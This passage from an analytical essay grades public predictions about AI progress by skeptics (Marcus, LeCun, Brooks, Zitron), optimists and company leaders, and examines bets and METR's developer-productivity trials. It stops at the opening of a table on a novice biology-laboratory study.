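A score of 94% is less impressive given what was predicted. Nine of the 17 predictions say that something will "continue": small profits, little US regulation, unreliability, hallucinations, reasoning errors, early previews of OpenAI products, driverless cars in only a few cities, copyright lawsuits, and trouble over power consumption. These are no-change forecasts, which also did well in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Several also lack a threshold. "Hallucinations will continue to haunt generative AI" would be true whether models invented one fact in ten or one in ten thousand, so even a large improvement would not have made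 it false.

The lower-confidence predictions did worse. One was that 2025 "could well be the year" when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but by October OpenAI's had reached $500 billion. Grading only the high-confidence group is legitimate, since people should be wrong more often about things they are unsure of, but a full record would include all three groups.

Marcus's first and boldest prediction for 2025, that AGI would not arrive that year, was correct. It contradicted Elon Musk, who had guessed in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025. In his predictions for 2026, Marcus said that AGI would not arrive before the end of 2027, that home robots would be "all demo and very little product", and that 2025 would be remembered as the peak of the bubble. He expects his accuracy to fall, because he thinks the field has become more open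 to new ideas.

Marcus's longest-standing claim is that making language models bigger will stop making them much better. In 2022 he wrote that AI was "hitting a wall", and that year the best score on the MATH benchmark rose from about 7% to 50.3%. His claim has failed as a forecast of what AI systems would be able to do, but it is harder to refute as a forecast about size alone, since much of the progress since 2024 has come from training models to reason at length before they answer. Marcus counts that in his favor, but someone who planned in 2022 for AI progress to stall would have been wrong whichever method produced the progress.

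### What LeCun said text could not teach

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a system trained only on text would never learn some basic facts about the physical world. His example was that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it.

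GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released the same year, answered the question correctly. Nearly all its training text predated the interview, so it is unlikely to have learned the answer from LeCun. He may have been right that nobody had written that sentence about tables, but he wrongly assumed that a model could learn only what someone had spelled out. Millions of descriptions of people moving things evidently contained enough information for the model to infer the answer.

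In 2023, LeCun put forward a more mathematical argument. A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that the model can never get back. An answer of *n* tokens is then right with probability

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

which shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. With one fatal token in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that such models could not be made factual without a major redesign.

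The formula is correct, but its assumptions don't describe current systems. Models do recover from errors, by noticing a mistake in their working and trying something else. Longer working has tended to make answers better, as it did for Minerva on MATH, whereas the formula implies that it should make them worse. The proofs that earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad would have been almost impossible for a system that could not recover from an error. LeCun can reply that training models to check themselves is a major redesign. The argument would then hold, but it would lose its practical meaning, because the redesign took about a year and kept the token-by-token method he had called doomed.

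His general position has not changed. In 2023 he called language models "an off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI, and at the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds *world models*, systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data. His position has not been refuted, and because he set no date, it won't be soon. He may be right that language models won't lead to human-level AI, but his examples of what they could not do were wrong.

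### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks had worked on AI and robots for four decades when he published a long list of predictions on 1 January 2018, with dates running to 2050. He has promised to grade them every New Year's Day until then. In most of them, he predicts that a capability will arrive "no earlier than" a given year. Some also have a "by" date.

| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Position by summer 2026 |
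|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo, the largest service, in five cities in 2025 and aiming for ten in 2026 |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within an area | Not before 2032 | Running in San Francisco, with remote human help |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
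| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context | Demonstration from 2023, products in 2025 | Not achieved, in his view |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | Not in use before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot that physically helps old people with several tasks | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that his predictions "held up pretty well" and that, if anything, he was slightly too optimistic, although many readers called him a pessimist in 2018. He deserves most of the credit he claims for his predictions about robots and cars. In 2017 he collected dated promises by car executives, and none of those that have since come due was kept.

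"No earlier than" predictions are forgiving, though, because they fail only if the thing happens early. If it never happens, the prediction is still correct, and so are all the more cautious ones that Brooks could have made instead. For example, his prediction about electric cars reaching a 30% share will be correct, but the actual share will be about a third of that, so his picture of the market in 2018 was quite far off.

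The one serious dispute is whether Waymo's service in San Francisco counts against Brooks's prediction. Brooks concedes that it "looks and feels like" the service he expected no earlier than 2032, and it arrived eight years before that date. He refuses to count it because people help the cars remotely. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymos encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent staff requests to confirm what to do at many of them. The backlog of requests contributed to blocked streets. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

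Brooks held this objection before the cars appeared. He wrote in 2019 that driverless meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely", and Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, rejected Waymo's service in a suburb of Phoenix for the same reason. But Waymo's remote staff mostly advise a car that is stuck, which is much less than operating it. In the 2018 prediction itself, Brooks wrote only that the service should do what Uber and taxis do.

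Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, relaxes this rule when judging whether 50 cities will have driverless taxis before 2028. He accepts services with remote help because he is confident that the total will fall short of 50 anyway. By the relaxed rule, his 2032 prediction has already failed. I would count it as a miss and note his explanation, but his scorecard gives readers enough facts to disagree with his grade.

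Brooks says he has never edited his predictions, but two of his scorecards differ on one date. The earliest date for a simpler taxi service, with fixed stops, is 2022 in the 2021 scorecard and 2021 in the 2026 scorecard. This does not change the verdict, since he holds that no such service appeared in either year.

Brooks's best-known correct prediction about AI itself was right about how long a new idea would take to spread, but it didn't identify the idea. He predicted in 2018 that a new big thing would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that somebody had already published papers about it. Language models fit that description, and the paper behind them dates from 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be language models, and in his January 2021 scorecard he listed GPT-3 under "overhyped stupidities".

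He marked his prediction about conversation as too optimistic. ChatGPT passed the half of his test that concerns fluent talk without repeated patterns, but he judged that it failed on long-term context. A more generous grader could have counted the prediction as correct, because OpenAI had by then given ChatGPT a memory that carries over between chats.

### Luu's review of Zitron

Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a popular newsletter, is angrier and less precise than the other three. The predictions Luu reviewed mix claims about what AI can do with claims about companies' finances, and the two kinds of claim need to be judged separately.

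Zitron's claims about capabilities are easy to judge. In 2024, he argued that hallucinations were about as rare as they would ever be. If so, AI would have stayed at about its 2024 level. According to simianwords, a Hacker News user who collects his predictions, he also said that year that he saw "no signs that the transformer-based architecture", the design behind nearly all language models, "can do significantly more". In January 2026, Zitron wrote that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Over roughly that year, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from about one hour to about five. According to Luu, Zitron had admitted to limited improvement by mid-2026.

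His claims about companies did no better, at least those that had come due:

- In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company". Its revenue grew 22% that year and 22% the next.
- He wrote that Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job. Gemini reached 750 million by the end of the year.
- He saw no realistic buyer for Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. It sold for $60 billion.

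Zitron gave no date for "dying", and Luu allows that Zitron might yet be right about Meta. Luu objects to the reasoning, which relied on an outside estimate of Facebook's user numbers that conflicted with most others. The confidence also matters, because anyone who calls a forecast absurd enough to be a sacking offence has in effect given it a probability near zero, which earns close to the worst possible Brier score if the forecast comes true.

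Luu is openly hostile to Zitron in the review. Luu compares him with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted mass famine for the 1970s, calls much of Zitron's output "nonsense" and suggests that Zitron's anger is an act. Luu wrote the review after four hours' sleep, graded everything alone and corrected one entry after a reader pointed out that it confused two OpenAI models. But Luu discloses no financial stake beyond ordinary index funds and some small early investments, and has been just as rude about futurists who promised too much.

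None of this matters much for the capability verdict, which anyone can check against published scores. It matters more for the financial claims, where a single grader has a lot of discretion in choosing predictions and interpreting vague ones. Luu also points out that if OpenAI and Anthropic both went bankrupt tomorrow, Zitron would have been right about the companies, but the models would be as capable as before.

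After one of his dated predictions, Zitron wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu finds that he made fewer dated claims from then on. Predictions without dates are harder to prove wrong, so a record of them is less useful for judging a forecaster's accuracy.

### Bets with written terms

Both sides of a bet must agree in advance on what would settle it. The table lists five bets, with the more skeptical side's position in the second column.

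| Bet | Doubter's position | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan Caplan and Matthew Barnett | No AI will get A's on five of six of Caplan's economics exams | January 2029 | GPT-4 got an A on one in March 2023 |
| "Vitor" and Scott Alexander, $100 | Image models will fail at least three of five complex scenes | June 2025 | Alexander has declared himself the winner |
| Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, no money | Under 8% chance of AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, against Yudkowsky's 16% or more | 2025 Olympiad | Two systems reached the gold score |
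| Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, $2,000 against $20,000 | AI will manage fewer than eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | Open |
| Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch, $5,000 against $25,000 | The AI market will crash | End of 2026 | Almost certainly lost |

Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made his bet after ChatGPT got a D on his labor economics midterm in January 2023. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. The bet is still open, because Caplan loses only if an AI gets five A's, and the deadline is some way off. But he is very unlikely to win.

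After his argument with Marcus, Alexander made a bet with a reader called Vitor, who doubted that image models would soon learn *compositionality*, which means putting the right attributes on the right objects. Alexander and Vitor agreed on five prompts, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. A model would get ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail.

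Alexander claimed victory within three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected that some details were wrong and that the pictures showed robots in place of people, which Imagen would not draw. He withdrew the claim, then claimed victory again in 2025 with pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The doubter was wrong that image models would not succeed within three years, but had a much better case than the first announcement suggested, because under strict grading they took most of that time.

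Christiano and Yudkowsky are both AI safety researchers who expect AI to transform the world, so neither is a skeptic in the usual sense. They disagreed about whether progress would be smooth, and in early 2022 they looked for a question on which their views gave different odds. The gold-level result was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's:

0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2

An observer who had thought the two equally reliable should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one. If no system had succeeded, the ratio would have been 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favor. Christiano therefore stood to lose much more credibility than Yudkowsky, as is usual for someone who bets against an unlikely event. A two-to-one ratio is also only modest evidence and hardly settles how AI will develop.

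The Marcus–Brundage bet is the most ambitious. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had left OpenAI two months before they agreed on it in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

- four that ordinary adults can do or learn, such as following the plot of a new film and answering questions about it
- two at the level of experts: legal briefs without invented cases, and 10,000 lines of bug-free code
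- four at the limit of human ability, namely Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays, Nobel-caliber discoveries, and turning proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify

A panel of judges will decide, and may count a task that AI could do at modest cost even if nobody has tried it. If AI manages eight of the ten tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, the bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20/22, or about 91%. AI can fail only two tasks, and three are prize-caliber, so it must achieve at least one of those. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. At that probability, a fair bet would have Marcus stake about five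 times as much as Brundage.

The bet is a poor test of most of the tasks. On the same page, Metaculus users gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about novels before 2030, and 90% that it would convert the proofs. Marcus could win in 2027 even if AI can do seven of the ten things on his list. The money is also a weak incentive, since both men have promised to donate their stakes and the result decides only who picks the charity.

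Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, offered to bet against Musk's suggestion that AGI would exist by 2029. Two years later, an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million on another challenge to Musk, about whether human-superior AGI would arrive by the end of 2025 (Marcus, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*). Musk is not known to have accepted either bet, and he would have lost the second.

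The last bet in the table, between Marcus Abramovitch and Remmelt, is about finance. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash as at least two of three things: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's below $400 million, or Nvidia's data center revenue below $8.5 billion in some quarter. The odds imply a 17% chance of a crash. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of $30.4 billion by the end of 2025, so revenue is now far above those levels. The thresholds were low to begin with, and a fall in share prices steep enough to make headlines would not have met them.

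### Which doubts held up

The claims that failed were mostly about specific tasks, such as the juice and table problems, complex pictures, an economics exam and Olympiad gold. A single success by any system was enough to disprove each one, and dozens of well-funded laboratories were trying. The claims that held were mostly about things that have to work everywhere or all the time. AGI requires a system to do nearly every task, a driverless taxi has to cope with a power cut as well as an ordinary day, and a reliable model must not invent even one important citation. Marcus and Brooks were both right about the second kind of claim and wrong about the first.

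A correct prediction deserves more credit when few others made it. Hardly any forecaster expected AGI by the end of 2025. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave 2042 as the date for human-level AI, and even Metaculus users, who had an easier definition, gave 2027 in August 2025. Marcus was right and Musk was wrong, but nearly everyone else agreed with Marcus. Brooks's predictions about cars deserve more credit, because in 2018 much of the industry had committed to earlier dates.

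Marcus's prediction of no AGI by the end of 2027 is a better test, because he has named a year and this time serious forecasters disagree with him about something close to AGI. Lifland and his colleagues now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

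## The records of company leaders and other optimists

Lifland's prediction about 2027 has not yet come due, but many earlier optimists' predictions have. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned scorecard, listed 11 forecasts in September 2026. Of the five that had come due, only the forecast that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. But the site logs "the loudest public predictions about AI", and loud predictions tend to be extreme, so its 20% success rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of optimists in general.

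The four misses came from Elon Musk of Tesla and xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks. The table includes three more predictions by Musk and Amodei.

| Prediction | Made | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: deep learning does better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Late for reading scans, wrong for the whole job |
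| Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | April 2019 | End of 2020 | None |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | Late 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman: AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Disputed |
| Amodei: AI better than almost all people at almost everything | January 2025 | 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Missed across the industry |
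| Amodei: AI writes essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Missed |

### Musk and Altman

Musk told investors in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, "for sure". A software update was supposed to turn customers' own cars into taxis, so the obstacle was software, not manufacturing. When Tesla finally opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in each car. Skeptics such as Brooks were right to doubt predictions about driverless cars, including Musk's.

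There is no agreed test for Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts with experts' later dates. But the prediction fails even in areas that favor AI. At the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, the best AI systems solved five of the six problems, while a handful of teenagers solved all six. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an unsigned blog post, says Musk postpones his date for AGI by twelve months every January. If AGI arrives in 2028, someone who has said "next year" every year since 2024 will probably be remembered for the one correct prediction rather than the three wrong ones.

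Altman was more careful when he wrote in January 2025 that "we may see" the first AI agents join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce (quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, 2026). AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss, which seems too harsh for the first half. OpenAI and its rivals did sell agents in 2025 that wrote software and operated web browsers, and companies paid for them. The second half is a prediction about impact, and there is little evidence that output had changed materially by the end of that year. The sentence is also almost impossible to score because "may" doesn't specify a probability, and if Altman meant 50%, his Brier score would be 0.25 whatever happened.

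### Amodei on AI-written code

On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or by 10 September at the latest. He said that in 12 months we might be in "a world where AI is writing essentially all of the code", as Entrepreneur quoted him that week.

Amodei's 90% prediction was clearly wrong across the industry. Google is one of the heaviest users of AI coding tools, and its chief executive had said that April that well over 30% of its new code involved AI suggestions. Amodei later applied the 90% figure to Anthropic's own code, though the prediction's phrase "a world" is hard to read as one company. Intelligibberish counts his later use of the figure among the cases of "quiet goalpost-moving".

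Even the narrower claim is hard to confirm. According to Anthropic's latest published figure, its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, eight months after the prediction window closed. The true share could be 90%, but Anthropic would presumably have written "over 90%" if it could. The figure is also Anthropic's own count, and Amodei may not have meant merged code.

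However, the same source put Claude's share of Anthropic's code in the low single digits before February 2025. By the following spring, a forecast that the share would stay that low would have been much further from the truth than Amodei's. He correctly predicted a very large and very fast change, but was wrong about when it would happen and how far it would spread.

The share of code is also a weaker measure than it sounds. Amodei said at the time that people would still have to tell the AI what to build and within what limits, and Entrepreneur cites engineers on Reddit who spend about half their time or more on coding. Suppose it is half, and AI takes over 90% of that half. The engineer still has 55% of the old workload, so output per engineer rises by a factor of at most

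1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8

If checking the AI's code then takes a fifth of the old working week, the factor falls to 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3. The headline share is 90% in both cases. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report of a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human reviewers became the bottleneck.

### Hinton and the radiologists

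At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten. The New Republic includes this qualification, but many retellings leave it out.

This was a capability forecast combined with career advice, and the two have turned out differently. AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, according to Knowable Magazine, which calls radiology medicine's hot spot for AI. If Hinton meant only reading scans, five years was too short and ten was perhaps about right. A forum thread called *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* interpreted the ten-year version to mean that radiologists would be completely replaceable by November 2026, legal requirements aside. By that standard he was wrong, because radiologists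 also discuss treatment with patients and perform image-guided procedures.

The advice was bad on either reading. The economist Christoph Herpfer said in an interview for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years and that there is still a shortage. Radiologists' average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. The physician who wrote the New Republic article knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

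Hinton went through his mistakes in June 2026 on the Big Technology podcast (Hinton (2026), in *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*). One was expecting faster reading to mean fewer radiologists. A good part of the cost of a scan is the radiologist's time, so when AI helps radiologists read faster, scans get cheaper and doctors order more of them.

A lower price alone probably isn't enough to explain this. If reading makes up 30% of the price of a scan and AI halves the reading time, the price falls by 15%. But the number of scans would have to double to keep the same radiologists busy, and few goods sell twice as well after a 15% discount. The backlogs are a more likely reason. Where patients already wait months for a scan because nobody is free to read it, faster reading means more scans even if the price doesn't fall. AI may also have saved radiologists much less than half their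 time so far.

Hinton also misjudged what radiologists do, because he took a former student as the model for the whole profession. The student, who had a medical degree and "didn't particularly like people", had become a radiologist and only interpreted scans.

A year earlier he had defended himself more briefly, saying that he had meant only image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). This supports the forecast but not the advice, which made sense only if reading scans was nearly the whole job. He was more candid on that point in the 2026 account. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but now says he was "way early". He also expects AI to replace everyone in call centres, where he thinks demand won't grow enough to make up for it. He gave no date for either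 prediction.

### Optimistic predictions that came true

The prediction of an Olympiad gold is the clearest success, because it had a named test and a deadline, and most forecasters thought a gold unlikely. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave it a 2.3% chance.

In August 2023 Amodei also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. The models of 2025 and 2026 arguably did. People often quote this as a failed prediction of AGI, which is a much higher bar. When Patel interviewed him again in 2026, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of two years is large for a forecast that looked only two or three years ahead, though it would be small for one of the surveys' forecasts about the 2040s.

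The most surprising success has been in mathematics. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and many lesser open problems followed within weeks. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who had predicted something like this. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

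Mathematicians may need years to confirm the Navier–Stokes proof, but the forecast's accuracy no longer depends on it alone. In late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. If that holds up, the surveyed researchers were wrong by almost three decades.

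However, three months before his forecast about mathematics, Schmidt had told a conference that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, which did not happen.

### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the broadest comparison of all these groups in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which covers the 18 months to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were more or less the only group to expect too much, "and only a little". His rule is that whatever company leaders say will happen in six months will happen in six to 18.

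Todd started with his own forecasts. In March 2025 he had published an article arguing there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, which included rough figures for the end of 2026. That August he joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and gave numerical answers to some of its questions. Experts, superforecasters and the public had answered the same questions, so his answers can be compared directly with theirs.

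| Measure | Todd's forecast | Other forecasts | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, easier tiers | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | Median expert 75% by 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 23% by end of 2026 | Median expert 14% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours by end of 2026 | Most expected 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
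| Share of work tasks done with AI | 12% by 2027 | Most expected 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| Annualized revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion by end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion, for OpenAI and Anthropic only | $100 billion for those two by July 2026 |

By Todd's count, three of his five forecasts fell within the ranges he had given and two were much too slow. The three are provisional because their dates had not arrived when he wrote. Sources also differ on one result, the LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives 33%, or five of 15 problems, while Todd gives 53%, which would be eight. His forecast was too low either way. On mathematics, he was nearly as wrong as the people he criticises, because he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. If the recent proofs stand, his Brier score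 for that forecast will be 0.86.

He gives two reasons why his forecasts of progress were too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also treated every point on a benchmark as equal. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Measuring progress by doublings works only for low scores, since a score of 60% can't double.

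Company leaders are harder to rank on the same scale. They chose their own questions, wording and deadlines, in interviews and blog posts, so their rank depends a good deal on which statements a grader picks. Todd's rule is also lenient, since it covers anything from an exact hit to an event that takes three times as long as predicted, and he chose it after seeing the results.

Applied to the predictions above, the rule does reasonably well on recent ones and badly on an older one. It extends the deadline for Amodei's prediction about 90% of code to September 2026. Anthropic may have reached that level by then, though it is less clear that the rest of the industry had. The deadline for Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human moves to about the end of 2027. His million robotaxis were due 20 months after he announced them, and they had still not appeared by the extended deadline of spring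 2024.

A critic could object to Todd's choice of period. The 18 months began soon after progress had sped up and ended just after a run of spectacular results in mathematics, so optimists were bound to look better than forecasters who expected some return to the older trend. A period starting in 2016 would include Hinton's prediction about radiologists and a decade of missed dates for driverless cars. The results in Todd's period also came largely from the same few models, so they are not independent. His ranking of superforecasters below experts looks especially fragile, because in LEAP's spring 2026 survey the superforecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach eight hours two years earlier than the experts did.

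The choice of measures matters more. Nearly all of Todd's measures are test scores, usage or revenue. He says that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that there has been none, so the cautious majority was right on those questions. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, thinks people in the industry were clearly right that AI would get much better very fast, but he questions their prediction that it would transform the world, asking what has happened to the growth and the job losses. A ranking that gave the two predictions equal weight would probably put company leaders lower. Naam adds that tests a computer can mark favor clear-cut tasks over the messy ones that fill most working days.

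These objections mostly narrow Todd's conclusion rather than overturn it. The underestimates of AI capabilities during this period were large and appeared on several different tests. Even the AI 2027 scenario, which many readers took for science fiction, was only about a third too fast, according to AI Futures Project's latest estimate, and its revenue figure was too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

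### Money and inside knowledge

Leaders' predictions "help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars" going into computing hardware and power supplies, according to Fortune (2025). A chief executive who predicts slow progress gives investors a reason to put their money elsewhere. This incentive is a good reason to discount leaders' predictions, but it doesn't show by how much. Critics who dismiss the predictions because of it would have forecast test scores since 2025 less accurately than people who almost fully believed the leaders. Skeptics can have money at stake too. LeCun, the critic Fortune relied on most, was starting a company to build a rival kind of AI before the end of that year.

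Leaders also know things that outsiders do not. Before the 2025 Olympiad, OpenAI's staff knew how their experimental model was doing at mathematics, while everyone else had to judge from public models that fell short of a bronze medal. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, because a model in the laboratory today is usually on sale within a year. It should therefore help most with short-term forecasts of what AI can do, and hardly at all with forecasts of how fast hospitals or customers will change.

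Company leaders' incentives and inside knowledge both push them towards optimism, so an outsider can't easily tell which is behind a bold claim. Forecasts of a company's own revenue offer a partial check, since leaders know their order books better than anyone. According to AI Forecast Ledger, TechCrunch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below the company's earlier projections. OpenAI had apparently been too optimistic about its own business, although by then the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed what independent superforecasters expected for the whole year.

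Another check is to compare what a company tells investors with what it says elsewhere. Anthropic filed for its stock market listing that same month, and thezvi noted in *AI #192* that its message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. A prospectus is useful for this comparison because American law lets investors sue over false statements in it, which they can't do in the same way over a prediction made on a podcast.

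## Predictions about usefulness, jobs and revenue

Revenue is evidence that customers want AI, but it doesn't measure how much more they get done with it. Randomized trials measure this more directly by randomly assigning who may use AI, or which tasks they may use it for. In two such trials, researchers also collected forecasts, and both times people overestimated AI's usefulness, although they had underestimated its test scores.

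### Programmers who expected to save time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial with 16 programmers. They had contributed for an average of five years to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help improve). In the trial, they completed 246 real tasks on these projects, such as fixing reported bugs, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

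| Forecast or measurement | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured in early 2025 | 19% more (2% to 39% more) |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured from August 2025, ten of the same developers | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
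| Measured from August 2025, 47 new developers | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |

(Confidence intervals are in brackets.)

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. The developers had expected 76 minutes and the economists 61.

The developers were free to ignore the AI when they thought it wouldn't help. If they had cared only about speed and had known when AI saved time, it could not have slowed them down. So they probably misjudged when to use it, although some also said the work took less effort with AI, which may be worth a little lost time. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they were not bad at estimating in general.

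Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The results don't rule out large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The slowdown fits what critics of AI coding tools had been saying, but their doubts were general, and so easier to get right than a numerical prediction. The trial also covers only one kind of programming.

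The result also became outdated quickly. METR (2026) ran a second experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, and both groups of developers seemed to work faster with AI, though both results are also consistent with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

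METR thinks the true time savings are probably larger than it measured, because the missing developers and tasks are the ones where people expected AI to help most. That is plausible, but the first trial is a reason for caution, since developers there expected AI to save them a lot of time and it slowed them down. Still, the 2025 slowdown, like Marcus's lists of chatbot errors, was weak evidence about the next generation of tools.

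Programmers report much larger gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, because AI can speed up tasks that have little value. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building a dashboard that would once have taken days, but that barely improves the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. In one version, respondents reported producing 1.3 times as much value in March 2025 and 2 times as much in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times as much for March 2027.

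These figures are probably too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly the developers in its first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own work, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked into seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect the public work of two and was confident both were exaggerating.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

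AI systems outperform experts on several written tests of biology, which has led to fears that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps in the laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

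| Completed the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
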